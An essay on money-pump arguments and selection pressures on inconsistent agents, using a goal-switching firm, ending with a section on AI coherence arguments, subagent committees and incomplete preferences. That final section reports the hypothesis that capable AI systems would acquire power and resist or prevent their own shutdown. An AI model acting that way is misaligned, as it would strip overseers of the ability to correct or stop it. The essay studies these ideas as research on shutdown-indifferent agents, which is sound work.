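A firm that ranks service above smoothness and cash has no cycle of preferences for a trader to exploit. But it may violate continuity, the axiom that a small enough chance of a bad outcome shouldn't outweigh a definite gain. In Gustafsson's example, someone likes two candy bars better than one but won't accept any risk of sudden death, however small, to get the second. Gustafsson finds money pumps against agents that violate the other axioms of expected utility theory, but only "almost" a money pump against those that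 violate continuity.

Suppose the firm has 10 points of service and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing one of them. A trader offers to cover the risk for a fee of 1. The firm puts expected service ahead of money, so it pays, and it would pay the same fee if the chance were one in a million. If replacing the lost point would cost the trader 50, the expected cost is 0.05 in the first case and 0.00005 in the second, so on average the trader keeps nearly the whole fee as profit.

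But this trader has sold cover that the firm wanted, and occasionally has to pay out on it. In a true money pump, the trader takes the fee and gives up nothing. Gustafsson therefore needs the further principle that it is irrational to pay a fixed amount for a change that is almost certain to make no difference. Gustafsson finds this compelling, though perhaps less so than the principle that one shouldn't pay for what one could keep for free.

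A firm with strict priorities is therefore more likely to overpay for a trade than to be led through a cycle of trades. Once the firm has removed a risk to service, the trader must find a new risk before charging again. The price can still be very high, because the firm would give up any amount of cash to protect service. *Generalizing Foundations of Decision Theory II*, a forum post, cites Stuart Armstrong's result that, in a generalised version of the argument, an agent is immune to money pumps exactly when it satisfies all the standard axioms except continuity. An agent that compares lists of expected utilities in order of priority, as in Hausner's theory, satisfies those axioms and so is immune in this sense.

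Setting a limit on acceptable risk can remove that immunity. Roumasset's farmer treats any risk up to 5% as safe, and so prefers a profitable, slightly risky technique to a safer one. But the farmer reverses that preference if a coin toss might force the farmer to use a third, even riskier technique instead.

Gustafsson's pump for violations of the independence axiom applies here. The farmer plans to use the safer technique if the coin allows a choice. A trader will then offer the profitable technique, and the farmer foresees accepting it, since the danger from the third technique will have passed by then. To keep the overall risk within the 5% limit, the farmer pays now to rule out the later offer, though refusing that offer would achieve the same result for free. Like the Upfront Money Pump, this pump works only on an agent that looks ahead.

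A trader could also target an agent with incomplete preferences. Suppose a firm can't rank A and B, and also can't rank B and A minus a fee. If it picks freely whenever it has no preference, it might exchange A for B and then B for A minus the fee. Gustafsson admits that this scheme is a poor one for the trader, because the firm might stop at B, and constructs a more elaborate money pump that forces the loss. Both schemes require the firm to be willing to choose between options it can't rank. A firm that accepts only changes that leave it no worse off on any of its goals, including cash, would keep A and pay nothing.

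### Losses without a trader

Agents can also lose by following their own preferences even when nobody is exploiting them. Rabinowicz discusses people who take a shortcut across a lawn. Each crossing saves time and does no visible damage, so one more always seems worthwhile. After enough crossings the lawn is ruined, and the walkers would rather have gone round it every time.

A firm can similarly waste money by changing its attended goal too often. Suppose its two goals both stand at 7, it can raise one of them by a point each week, and every change of goal costs 1 for meetings and retraining. If it always works on the larger shortfall, and stays with its current goal when the two are tied, it proceeds as follows:

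1. It raises service to 8.
2. It switches and raises smoothness to 9.
3. It switches and raises service to 10.
4. It switches and raises smoothness to 10.

This takes six weeks and costs 3. If the firm had finished service before turning to smoothness, it would also have taken six weeks, but switched only once and paid 1. The firm may have a stable utility function, such as the sum of squared shortfalls, which would protect it from a trader. It loses money because that function leaves out the cost of switching.

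The losses can be much larger when work on one goal damages the other. Suppose the firm loses two points on one goal for every point it gains on the other, whichever goal it works on. It starts from A and always works on the goal below 10 until that goal reaches 10.

| Attended goal | Service after the work | Smoothness after the work |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothness | 8 | 10 |
| Service | 10 | 6 |
| Smoothness | 2 | 10 |

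The first repair replaces the shortfall in smoothness with an equal shortfall of 2 in service, because the surplus in service absorbs half the damage. Each later repair creates a shortfall twice as large as the one it removes, so the shortfall is 4 after the second repair and 8 after the third. The firm would have done better to leave A alone. A rule against dealing with the same trader twice would not help here, but a floor under the satisfied goal would stop the firm before the damage began.

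### What a money pump needs

Firms that switch goals are common, but a trader could run a money pump on one only under special conditions:

- **The goals are tradeable.** The trader has to be able to hand over 4 points of smoothness and take away 4 points of service. Firms can buy spare capacity or faster delivery, but a good reputation with customers takes time to build and nobody can swap it back the next day.
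- **The offers keep coming.** One swap is an ordinary purchase. The trader has to return with A after selling B, and must have each bundle available when the firm wants it. Several traders could have the same effect without planning to, if some sold the firm A and others sold it B.
- **The agent doesn't learn.** The firm has to go on paying without noticing that it has held the same bundle before, with more cash.

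The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that only a myopic agent would let this happen. Rabinowicz's persistent trader shows that an agent with foresight can also be drained, but a switching agent can protect itself with memory alone. It could refuse any bundle that would leave it poorer than at some earlier time and no better off on any goal. After exchanging A for B, the firm has 99 in cash. Buying A back would leave it with A and 98, when it once had A and 100, so it refuses. The firm has to compare levels instead of just recognising old bundles, because otherwise the trader could pass off C 12 and S 7.9 as a new bundle.

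## Whether competition and natural selection would remove such agents

A firm that pays to swap bundle A for bundle B, and then pays to swap back, ends up poorer than a rival that keeps what it has. The rival could use the money it saves to cut prices or expand, and so drive the firm out of business. If competition reliably worked this way, economists could assume that established firms have stable preferences without asking how their managers think.

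### The case for removal

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), Armen Alchian argued that economists can predict which firms will survive without knowing what their managers intend. Only firms that make profits stay in business, whether the profits come from foresight or luck. Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they had picked at random, only one of which had petrol stations. The travellers still driving much later would all be on that road, although none had planned for fuel.

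Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that a business that happens to act as a profit maximiser would will prosper and expand, while other businesses lose resources. He concluded that economists can treat firms "as if they were seeking rationally to maximize their expected returns". Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, call this the market selection argument. They note that Alchian was more sceptical and thought that a firm only had to do better than its rivals.

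Blume and Easley (2002) examine two versions of the argument separately in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*. In one, firms grow by reinvesting their earnings, so the most profitable firms grow fastest. In the other, investors refuse to fund firms that don't maximise profit. Both versions concern profit rather than consistency. A firm with a stable utility function may care little about profit, and competition threatens a firm in an exchange cycle only because the cycle costs money.

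Orderly markets are also poor evidence that competition has removed inconsistent agents. Gary Becker showed in 1962, in *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory*, that a market can respond to prices in the usual way even if its members choose at random. Suppose 1,000 managers each divide 100 at random between service and smoothness, and a point of either costs 10. On average they spend 50 on service and buy 5 points. If the price of service doubles, the same spending buys only 2.5 points, so demand falls even though none of the managers has a ranking of outcomes.

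### Radner's model of attention

In 1975 Radner asked whether a manager who puts out fires, always working on whichever activity is doing worst, can keep a business going. He and Michael Rothschild developed the answer in *On the allocation of effort* (1975).

The manager supervises several activities and can work on one each period. The performance of activity i rises by ηᵢ on average when the manager works on it and falls by ξᵢ on average when the manager doesn't. The changes are random and independent across activities, and their distribution depends only on which activity the manager is working on. The business survives if no activity's performance ever falls to zero.

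If the manager spends a share aᵢ of the time on activity i, its average growth per period is

gᵢ = aᵢηᵢ − (1 − aᵢ)ξᵢ = aᵢ(ηᵢ + ξᵢ) − ξᵢ.

A manager who puts out fires attends to an activity that lags behind until it catches up, and neglects one that is ahead. When the business can grow at all, every activity therefore grows at the same long-run rate, ζ. Setting gᵢ equal to ζ gives the share of attention that each activity receives:

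aᵢ = (ζ + ξᵢ) / (ηᵢ + ξᵢ).

The shares have to add up to 1, which determines the growth rate:

ζ = (1 − Σᵢ ξᵢ/(ηᵢ + ξᵢ)) / Σᵢ 1/(ηᵢ + ξᵢ).

The term ξᵢ/(ηᵢ + ξᵢ) is the share of time that activity i needs just to stay level. Seshadri and Shapira derive it in *Managerial Allocation of Time and Effort* by setting the gains from attention equal to the losses from neglect. The numerator of ζ is the share of time left after this maintenance.

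Suppose service gains 3 points when the manager attends to it and smoothness gains 1, and each loses 1 point when neglected. Holding service steady takes 1/4 of the manager's time and holding smoothness steady takes 1/2, which leaves 1/4. The growth rate is (1/4)/(3/4), or 1/3 of a point per period. Service gets 1/3 of the manager's time and smoothness gets 2/3, because smoothness improves more slowly.

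If the gains and losses were exact instead of average, three periods might go as follows, starting from 10 points of service and 12 of smoothness.

| Period | Attended goal | Service afterwards | Smoothness afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Service | 13 | 11 |
| 2 | Smoothness | 12 | 12 |
| 3 | Smoothness | 11 | 13 |

The two goals are tied after the second period, so under Radner's rule the manager stays with the current one. After three periods both goals are one point higher, and the pattern repeats.

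Radner proved that putting out fires has a positive probability of survival if ζ is above zero, provided that every activity starts above zero and a neglected activity has some chance of not falling in any given period. If ζ is zero or negative, no rule has any chance of survival. Putting out fires can therefore survive whenever any rule can.

No other rule can succeed where this one must fail, because for every activity to grow faster than ζ, each would need a larger share of attention than it gets from putting out fires, and those shares already add up to 1. If ζ is negative, at least one activity must decline on average under any rule. If ζ is zero, random fluctuations eventually bring an activity down to zero. In the example, adding a third activity that gains 1 with attention and loses 1 without it would raise the time needed for maintenance to 1.25 times the time available, and the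 business would fail whatever the manager did.

The manager doesn't need to know any of these rates. Someone who did know them could follow a fixed timetable of one period on service and then two on smoothness, and both goals would again grow by 1/3 per period. But if the gain from attending to service fell from 3 to 2, service would stop growing under that timetable, and random fluctuations would eventually ruin the business. A manager who switches to whichever goal falls below its aspiration would come to spend 2/5 of the time on service and 3/5 on smoothness, without having to work out what had changed, and both goals would grow by 1/5 per period.

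Radner also modelled a manager with one activity, who rests until performance has fallen a set distance below its last peak and then works until it regains that peak. The last step of a recovery can overshoot the old peak, so the peaks tend to rise. If average growth is positive, the probability of ever failing shrinks exponentially as the starting level rises.

### Limits of the theorem

Radner's theorem concerns whether survival is possible, and another rule may make survival more likely than putting out fires does. If service fluctuates wildly and smoothness barely changes, a manager might do better to build up a larger reserve of service. Putting out fires also does not maximise total growth. Until smoothness reached zero, a manager who worked only on service would gain 2 points per period across the two goals, compared with 2/3 of a point for one who puts out fires.

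The setbacks in the model are random, and nobody studies the manager's habits to profit from them. If someone took f points from each activity in every period, each growth rate would fall by f, and so would ζ. The business in the example could survive this drain only if it were less than 1/3 of a point per period.

The manager also never receives an offer to trade service for smoothness. The theorem therefore supports switching effort between goals, but not judging offers by the attended goal alone.

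The result can reverse if switching itself lowers performance. Seshadri and Shapira report that Rothschild later added such a penalty and found that putting out fires may fail where working in longer spells would succeed. Suppose each switch takes one point off both goals. The manager in the table switches twice every three periods, so each goal gains 1 point and loses 2. If the manager instead spent four periods on service and then eight on smoothness, each goal would gain 4 points over the twelve periods and lose only 2. Both goals would need to start high enough to withstand the longer neglect.

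In Seshadri and Shapira's model, a manager has a long-term project and several short-term tasks that interrupt it. Each interruption sets the project back by a fixed amount. The manager can reduce these losses by letting each task slip further and then improving it by more, but this makes the time available for the project less predictable. In their examples, two short-term tasks leave about 81% of the manager's time for the project, eight tasks of the same kinds leave 23%, and ten would leave 4% at the same rates.

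### Satisficing firms in a competitive industry

Radner's manager has no competitors. Winter's *Satisficing, Selection, and the Innovating Remnant* (1971) models an industry in which firms keep their present methods while profits are satisfactory and look for new ones when profits are not. In the model, profitable firms expand and unprofitable ones shrink.

Such firms might all settle for the same poor method, since none would face a better competitor. Winter therefore assumed that some firms, the innovating remnant, keep trying new methods even when they are doing well. When one finds a better method, it expands, prices fall, and the other firms' profits become unsatisfactory, so they also look for better methods. Winter gave conditions under which this process leads to the same equilibrium as ordinary profit maximisation.

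Competition in this model removes bad methods, but it doesn't require firms to stop satisficing. A firm in an exchange cycle might adapt in the same way. Once the fees made its profits unsatisfactory, its managers would look for the cause and might set a minimum level for each satisfied goal. This would work only if they were willing to change how they judge offers, rather than just look for a cheaper way to make deliveries.

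Nelson and Winter (1982), in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, developed this approach with simulations of firms that follow decision rules and search for better ones. They warned that the most profitable rule may depend on market conditions. Competition in one period could then remove a rule that would have been the best in the next.

### Why profit maximisers may fail

Friedman's argument assumes that firms that maximise profit are the ones that survive. Dutta and Radner show that these firms can instead be the ones that fail when earnings are uncertain and bankruptcy is possible. In their model, a firm can pay its earnings out to its owners or keep them as a reserve, and it fails if the reserve reaches zero. They define profit as the expected total of payouts, with later payouts counting for less.

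A larger reserve protects the firm, but the owners can't spend the money in it. Above some level b*, a little more protection is worth less than an immediate payout, so a profit-maximising firm pays out everything above b*. Because its reserve never grows beyond that level, a run of losses long enough to exhaust it will eventually occur.

Suppose earnings average 2 a year with a variance of 20, and the interest rate is 5%. Dutta and Radner's formulas then put b* at about 18.7, and a firm that starts with this reserve lasts 94 years on average. Another firm with the same earnings and starting reserve pays out a steady 1 a year and keeps the rest. If average earnings m are higher than payouts w, the probability that a firm never fails is

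1 − exp(−2(m − w)y / s),

where y is the starting reserve and s is the variance of earnings. For this firm the probability is about 85%.

Investors may fund a firm that doesn't maximise profit. If it is more productive than the least productive firm that attracts funds, it can pay the market return and still keep some money in reserve. Dutta and Radner prove that if new firms keep arriving, both profit maximisers and firms of this kind, the proportion of profit maximisers among the surviving firms tends to zero. In their model, the market selection argument holds only if entrepreneurs can copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit.

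Competition may affect firms' wealth differently from their numbers. Dutta and Radner mention a 1992 model by Dutta and Sundaram in which firms that aim to survive become the majority, while the few remaining profit maximisers hold most of the wealth. Dutta and Radner also acknowledge that the threat of a takeover could stop managers from building up large reserves.

A firm that aims to survive can have a stable utility function, so these results don't show that inconsistent firms do well. But they show that a firm can afford some waste. Suppose the firm that pays its owners 1 a year also loses 0.5 a year in fees in an exchange cycle. Its probability of never failing drops from 85% to 61%, still better than the profit maximiser's zero. If the fees reach 1 a year, they use up everything the firm would have added to its reserve, and it is certain to fail eventually.

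### Patience and beliefs

Profit maximisers do better when firms can grow only by reinvesting their earnings. In Blume and Easley's 2002 model, each owner divides the firm's revenue between personal consumption and reinvestment. The owner's discount factor β is the weight on next year's consumption relative to this year's, and R is the firm's marginal return on investment. Firm k's share of all capital shrinks to zero if another firm h keeps a sufficient advantage, so that the product over time of

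(βₖRₖ) / (βₕRₕ)

tends to zero. If the owners are equally patient, the firm with the consistently higher return drives out the other.

However, a less profitable firm can gain share if its owner is more patient. An owner with a discount factor of 0.95 and a return of 10% has a βR of 1.045, while one with a discount factor of 0.99 and a return of only 7% has a βR of 1.059. The first firm may be better run, but its share shrinks because its owner consumes more of its earnings.

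Even when only profit maximisers remain, the economy may not settle into an efficient equilibrium. As firms grow, prices change, and so does the relative profitability of different technologies. Blume and Easley give examples in which output keeps cycling. They think this supports the economist Tjalling Koopmans's objection that those who base their belief in profit maximisation on selection should model the selection process itself.

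The argument is weaker when it relies on investors. If all investors correctly foresee which firms will maximise profit, they never fund the others, so selection has nothing to remove. If their expectations differ, investors who are wrong may grow richer and keep funding firms that don't maximise profit.

Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, found that when people can trade claims on every possible outcome, their survival in the market depends only on their discount factors and beliefs. Other things being equal, markets favour people who learn by Bayes' rule and whose initial beliefs allow for the truth. If some of these claims can't be traded, the result may fail, and other features of people's preferences can matter. In later work on asset prices, Blume and Easley showed that meeting the conditions known to be necessary for survival doesn't guarantee it.

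These results explain which utility maximisers survive, but they don't show that maximisers would defeat goal switchers. Dutta and Radner describe a 1992 model by Blume and Easley in which the most successful investment rule need not be consistent with utility maximisation. A simple bet illustrates how selection acts on behaviour, whatever the reasons for it. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and a bet on heads pays even money. Someone who maximises expected wealth stakes everything on each toss and has nothing left after the first tails. Someone who always stakes a fifth of their wealth grows richer by about 2% per toss in the long run. The second person acts like a maximiser of the logarithm of wealth, but may only be following a rule of thumb.

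### Competition between traders

How much an agent loses in a cycle of exchanges depends on what traders can charge. Laibson and Yariv (2007) proved in *Safety in Markets* that many people whom a monopolist could exploit lose nothing in competitive markets.

Laibson (2018) gives an example in the lecture *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*. A consumer starts with 3 units to consume on day 1, 2 units on day 2 and 1 unit on day 3. On day 1 she maximises ln c₁ + ½(ln c₂ + ln c₃), so she would like equal amounts on days 2 and 3. She expects to still want this on day 2, but by then she maximises ln c₂ + ½ ln c₃ and would prefer to consume more that day than on day 3.

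| | With a monopolist | With competing traders |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After the trade on day 1 | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After the trade on day 2 | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

When a monopolist trades with an agent who changes her mind, he makes each offer just good enough for her to accept, and she ends up with less on every day. When traders compete, none of them can charge more than the going price, so she gets back what she started with, even though she changes her mind in the same way.

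Competition among traders would also help a firm that keeps swapping A and B. If arranging a swap costs each trader 0.02, competition pushes the fee towards 0.02, and the firm pays about 2 for a hundred swaps instead of the 100 that a single trader collected.

Some loss remains when trading is costly. In *Safety in Markets*, an earlier version of the paper, Yariv and Laibson (2004) concluded that, with transaction costs, only agents who mispredict their own behaviour would plausibly make a series of losing trades. A firm that doesn't foresee which goal it will attend to next is such an agent.

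Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, explain that the theorem also requires consumers to know future prices and to have time-separable preferences, meaning that the value of consumption on one day doesn't depend on consumption on another. The firm's judgement of its next bundle depends on the bundle it already holds, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

Selden and Wei describe a counterexample by Laibson and Yariv in which preferences are not time-separable. On day 1 the agent cares only about day 3. On day 2 it maximises ln(c₁ + αc₂ + c₃) + c₂, with α between 0 and 1. Suppose α is ½, all prices are 1, and the agent consumes nothing on day 1. With 0.8 units left on day 2, the agent would consume 0.6 and leave 0.2 for day 3, but with only 0.5 units left, it would save them all. On day 1 the agent therefore prefers to give up 0.3 units for nothing. Competition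 between traders can't prevent this loss, because the agent accepts it to influence its own later choice.

Competition also does not protect people from every bad trade. In another of Laibson's examples, a consumer starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units over three days and trades at competitive prices to 3, 2 and 1. She loses no money, but by her standards on each of those days, she would have been better off not trading.

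Buyers who look at only one feature of a product can also lose in a competitive market. Laibson found a printer for $29.99 whose ink would cost $2,400 over four years at the recommended usage. A bank account with hidden fees shows why rivals may not correct the mistake. Suppose an account costs a bank $10 a year to run. Half the customers overlook the fees and pay $8 in them, while the rest avoid them with effort worth $1. Competition lowers the advertised price to $6, at which the bank breaks even. A rival that charges $10 with no hidden fees attracts nobody, because customers who overlook the fees think they are paying $6, and those who understand them would rather pay $6 and make the effort. A firm that judges offers only by the goal it is attending to is open to similar losses on its other goals.

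### When changing course pays

Some switching back and forth that looks wasteful helps a firm compete. In *Being Efficiently Fickle*, Jack Nickerson and Todd Zenger (2002) considered firms that centralise, decentralise and centralise again although their circumstances have hardly changed. A firm can change its formal structure quickly, but people's habits and contacts adjust slowly. By alternating between two structures, the firm can keep the way its people work between the extremes that either structure would eventually produce.

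Suppose the best degree of central coordination is 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. A centralised structure raises coordination by 5 points a month, and a decentralised one lowers it by 5. A firm that kept one structure would end up at 100 or 0. If it starts at 40 and changes structure every four months, it moves between 40 and 60. Alternating works better than keeping one structure when the best position lies between the extremes and reorganising is cheap. If habits adjusted at once, the firm would jump from one extreme to the other, and if they hardly adjusted, it would have little reason to switch.

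An observer might see this firm pay to centralise and then pay to undo the change. One unchanging preference for a coordination level close to 50 explains both payments, because the firm starts from a different level each time. The bird whose choices between field, hedge and garden formed a circle was likewise maximising its chance of survival.

Natural selection may also favour aspiration levels that move. *Adaptive Cardinal Utility* (Robson, Whitehead and Robalino, 2022) models individuals who can make only coarse distinctions between rewards, and finds that adapting utility to experience can minimise their mistakes. Suppose an animal choosing between two rewards can tell only whether each is above or below a threshold, and rewards are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10. With a threshold of 5, it can tell the two apart half the time and must guess otherwise, so it chooses the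 smaller reward a quarter of the time. If rewards later range from 10 to 20, they are all above the old threshold, so the animal always guesses and is wrong half the time. Raising the threshold to 15 brings its error rate back to a quarter.

If there is only one kind of reward, changing the animal's aspiration level can create or remove ties, but it never makes the animal rank a smaller reward above a larger one. Changing aspiration levels can reverse the ranking of two bundles when the animal has several goals, and selection for finer distinctions wouldn't necessarily prevent this.

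### Which kinds of selection punish exchange cycles

If a firm only has to stay solvent, it can remain in an exchange cycle as long as the fees are smaller than what it would otherwise add to its reserves. But even fees that small can reduce its market share. Suppose two firms reinvest all their earnings, one at a return of 6% and the other at 5% because it pays for repeated swaps. After 100 years, the second firm is 39% of the size of the first, and after 500 years it is less than 1%. Even a small permanent loss eventually leaves a firm far behind its competitor, but this may take so long that the firm changes its rule first.

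A trader who learns the firm's rule can drain the firm's money faster if the trader has no competitors, because the trader can then charge whatever the firm will pay. Exchange cycles are therefore most dangerous where one party controls both swaps and can repeat them, and least dangerous where many traders compete and swaps cost little to arrange.

None of this affects a firm that switches only its effort between goals and refuses swaps that would take it round a cycle. Switching is its main extra cost, and this favours spending longer on each goal. That pressure could also end exchange cycles in firms that keep floors under the goals they have met, if it leads them to finish each goal before switching. Without the floors, spending longer on each goal would only slow the cycle.

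## AI systems built from several parts

Some forecasts about advanced AI rest on what researchers call a coherence argument, which is much like the one economists made about firms. The argument is that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will sometimes waste resources, and a highly capable agent won't, so highly capable AI systems will behave as expected-utility maximisers. Many who accept this argument also expect such systems to acquire power and resist shutdown, because a system that is off can't pursue its goals.

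An AI system may consist of several parts with different goals. A factory might use one program to manage deliveries and another to manage the production schedule. Even if each program has a stable utility function, the whole system may not have one, depending on how the programs share control.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected in 2023 that no theorem supports the first step of the argument. The often-cited theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern shows that an agent's preferences fit expected utility if and only if they are complete, transitive, independent and continuous. It contains nothing about wasting resources. Money-pump arguments are meant to link violating these conditions to wasting resources, but they need further assumptions about how agents choose.

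Thornley focused on completeness. Someone may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still have none when a dollar is added to the egg. A person who was truly indifferent between the two would take the egg and the dollar.

Thornley also proved results about shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) explains that these results assume an agent plans by backward induction and has transitive preferences that don't depend on what else is on offer. Under these and other conditions, an agent that thinks it can do more good by staying on will prevent its own shutdown. The results don't cover a goal-switching agent that can't predict which goal it will attend to next, because it doesn't plan by backward induction. That doesn't make the agent safe, since it may still treat shutdown as an obstacle to whichever goal is unmet.

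### A committee with vetoes

Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, described a system that nobody can money-pump but that has no utility function. The system is a committee of two choosing a pizza. One member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and neither minds the other topping. The committee changes its pizza only if both agree. If it has a pepperoni pizza or a mushroom pizza, it will not exchange one for the other, because the member who wants the current topping vetoes the exchange.

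Suppose the firm works like this, with one part for customer service (C) and one for production smoothness (S). The service part vetoes exchanging bundle A (C 12, S 8) for bundle B (C 8, S 12), and the production part vetoes exchanging B for A, so the exchange cycle disappears.

These vetoes also block some improvements. From B, the firm could move to C 10 and S 10 and meet both aspiration levels, but the production part vetoes the move because smoothness would fall from 12 to 10. If each part instead considered only its shortfall from its own aspiration level, the production part would accept this move, and both exchanges between A and B would remain blocked. But a firm at C 8 and S 9 still could not move to C 10 and S 8.9, because the production part would veto the loss of a tenth of a point in smoothness.

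Wentworth argued that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences over finitely many outcomes, as long as the preferences contain no cycle. Each member has an ordinary utility function, and the committee accepts a change only if it lowers no member's utility. The smallest number of members needed is called the order dimension of the preferences. For A, B, and C 10 and S 10, two members are enough.

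One reader worried that this proves too much, since people who talk about parts of a mind usually mean more than incomplete preferences. Wentworth replied that ruling out cycles is already a strong restriction. An electric field has a potential, which corresponds to a utility function, only because the energy needed to move a charge around any closed loop is zero. Most possible fields don't have this property.

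### Splitting states

The committee can also represent preferences that depend on the past. In Wentworth's example, someone prefers New York to Boston if they came from Washington, but Boston to New York if they came from Philadelphia. Wentworth splits New York into two states, one for each route. The traveller can't move directly between these states, so needs no preference between them.

Wentworth's main example is a financial market. Two markets with the same prices may respond differently to the same offer because wealth is distributed differently among their traders. This distribution is a hidden state, and the traders won't vote to redistribute the wealth.

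Splitting states doesn't give a stable utility function to the firm that pays to swap A for B and then pays to swap back. The trades it accepts depend only on the bundle it holds, not on how it got that bundle, so there is no reason to split either state.

A committee can, however, represent the preferences of a firm that notices it is going round in circles and stops. Wentworth points out that a cycle detector has a memory, which changes as the system trades. The firm's full state includes that memory, so it is new even if the firm holds A again.

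### When the unmet goal takes control

Another reader of Wentworth's post kept the same two pizza lovers but changed how they share power. Whenever the committee has a pepperoni pizza, the member who likes pepperoni becomes weak and loses control to the other, who exchanges the pizza for a mushroom one. That member then becomes weak and loses control to the first. The committee keeps switching between the two pizzas, although neither member's preferences change.

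This is the original goal-switching firm, with a separate part for each goal. The table compares it with the two committees.

| How the parts share control | A to B | B to A | B to C 10, S 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each part vetoes any fall in its goal | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Each part vetoes a fall only below its aspiration level | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts |
| The part with the unmet goal decides | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |

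For the second row, a fall counts as below the aspiration level even if the goal was already short.

Giving control to the dissatisfied part doesn't always produce a cycle. In another of the reader's versions, that part can remove the topping it doesn't care about but can't immediately add its own. A pepperoni pizza becomes a plain cheese one. The committee can then agree to add both toppings, which satisfies both members, so neither takes control again. The firm has a cycle because the part in control can reach its own target directly, and doing so makes the other part worse off.

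A reader concluded that Wentworth's argument depended mostly on the rule of unanimous agreement, and Wentworth agreed. We can therefore infer little about whether anyone could exploit an AI system from the fact that it has several parts.

### Contracts between the parts

Wentworth later decided that even the committee with vetoes was wasteful. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had argued that its members would make deals with each other. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) sets out the argument with another pizza example, which also works with bundles.

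Suppose the firm holds C 11 and S 7. Bundle A is better on both goals, but the firm can only get it by exchanging what it has for B, and then B for A. The service part vetoes the first exchange and the production part vetoes the second, so the firm stays where it is. Both parts would gain a point if each gave up one veto.

A simple deal may be unfair if one of these offers comes more often than the other. Suppose the firm gets one offer each time. 40% of the time it holds C 11 and S 7 and can exchange it for B, and 60% of the time it holds B and can exchange it for A. If both parts drop their vetoes, the firm ends up with B less often than before, and average smoothness falls. Wentworth and Lorell's solution is to randomise, so here the production part drops its veto with a probability of two-thirds.

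| Result | With both vetoes | With neither veto | With the randomised deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| C 11, S 7 | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Bundle A | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| Bundle B | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| Average service | 9.2 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| Average smoothness | 10.0 | 9.6 | 10.4 |

The randomised deal leaves the frequency of B unchanged and turns every C 11, S 7 into an A. Both averages rise by 0.4.

Wentworth and Lorell claim that a committee can make a profitable deal whenever it prefers one outcome to another and can't rank a third against either. They call such preferences strongly incomplete. If a system's preferences aren't strongly incomplete, a utility function can represent them by treating unranked outcomes as equally good. A committee that keeps making profitable deals should therefore end up as a single utility maximiser.

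The same reasoning counts against the system in which the unmet goal takes control. If both parts value the cash the system spends on fees, they would gain from agreeing in advance not to swap A and B repeatedly. Whether they could make such an agreement depends on whether the part in control can break it.

Wentworth and Lorell offered the argument as a sketch and listed several problems with it. The parts have to think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. That is odd for two independent agents, but it makes sense if a designer or a training process chooses the preferences beforehand. The parts may also disagree about which offers are likely. There may then be no probability that suits both, although they might be able to bet with each other. The contract may also need to change as the parts learn more.

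### Looking ahead without a complete ranking

Thornley replied that Wentworth and Lorell had considered only one way to choose with incomplete preferences. Under what Thornley called the Caprice Rule, an agent could instead reject any series of trades if another available series would be at least as good by all its utility functions and better by at least one of them. At C 11 and S 7, an agent following this rule would not stay where it was if it knew it could go through B to A. It could stop at B or continue to A, and it would still have no preference between A and B.

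This defence requires foresight, but Thornley argued that an agent without foresight is under no pressure to change its preferences either. If it doesn't know that B would have led to A, staying at C 11 and S 7 is like failing to buy a lottery ticket that would have won, which gives it no reason to blame its preferences.

Wentworth answered that an agent can think ahead without knowing which offers will come. Thornley responded by treating B as a gamble. If there is an even chance that someone will later offer A, and the agent would take it, accepting B averages 10 on each goal. That is worse on service but better on smoothness than the alternative, which scores 11 on service and 7 on smoothness, so neither choice is a clear mistake.

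A designer who knows which offers are likely could still complete the agent's preferences in advance. Thornley showed that this doesn't always help. Suppose an agent must choose between two options, and there is an even chance that either one will turn out to be the mistake, because choosing the other would have led to something better. If the agent chooses the first option with probability p, its chance of a mistake is

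0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5.

Committing it to one option doesn't change this. The designer gains only when some offers are more likely than others.

Wentworth also suspected that the Caprice Rule completes an agent's preferences gradually, since each arbitrary choice limits what the agent can choose later. Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) addresses both disputes with formal proofs. Under Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, an agent may choose any currently acceptable plan that was not beaten at an earlier stage by another currently acceptable plan. An agent that uses this rule with backward induction never accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain, even under uncertainty.

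Petersen uses the example of a mule to show that a choice need not create a preference. The mule is hungry and thirsty and can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up. But the mule could just as well have chosen the water, so its decision to walk towards the hay doesn't mean that it prefers hay.

Petersen also considered agents that can't foresee all their future choices. If no new options appear, the rule doesn't complete their preferences at all. If new options appear, the number of options the agents can't compare limits how far the rule can complete their preferences, and some pairs always remain unranked.

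A critic commenting on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* thought this only moved the problem to the start, when the agent chooses its plan. This matters for shutdown because Thornley hopes to build agents with no preference between an early shutdown and a later one, so that they won't spend resources to bring about either. Wentworth asked whether an agent that had settled on a plan would still refuse to spend resources to influence its shutdown button. Petersen had not yet analysed an agent that met all of Thornley's other requirements.

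Thornley and Petersen make a good case that incomplete preferences need not cause an agent any loss it can foresee. Wentworth and Lorell's argument is stronger when the agent itself is short-sighted but its training rewards good results over many trades. A further weakness, which Thornley acknowledged, is that an agent with incomplete preferences may not mind having them completed.

Neither side defends cyclic preferences. Petersen's proofs require that no cycle includes a strict preference, so they don't apply to the firm that pays to swap A and B.

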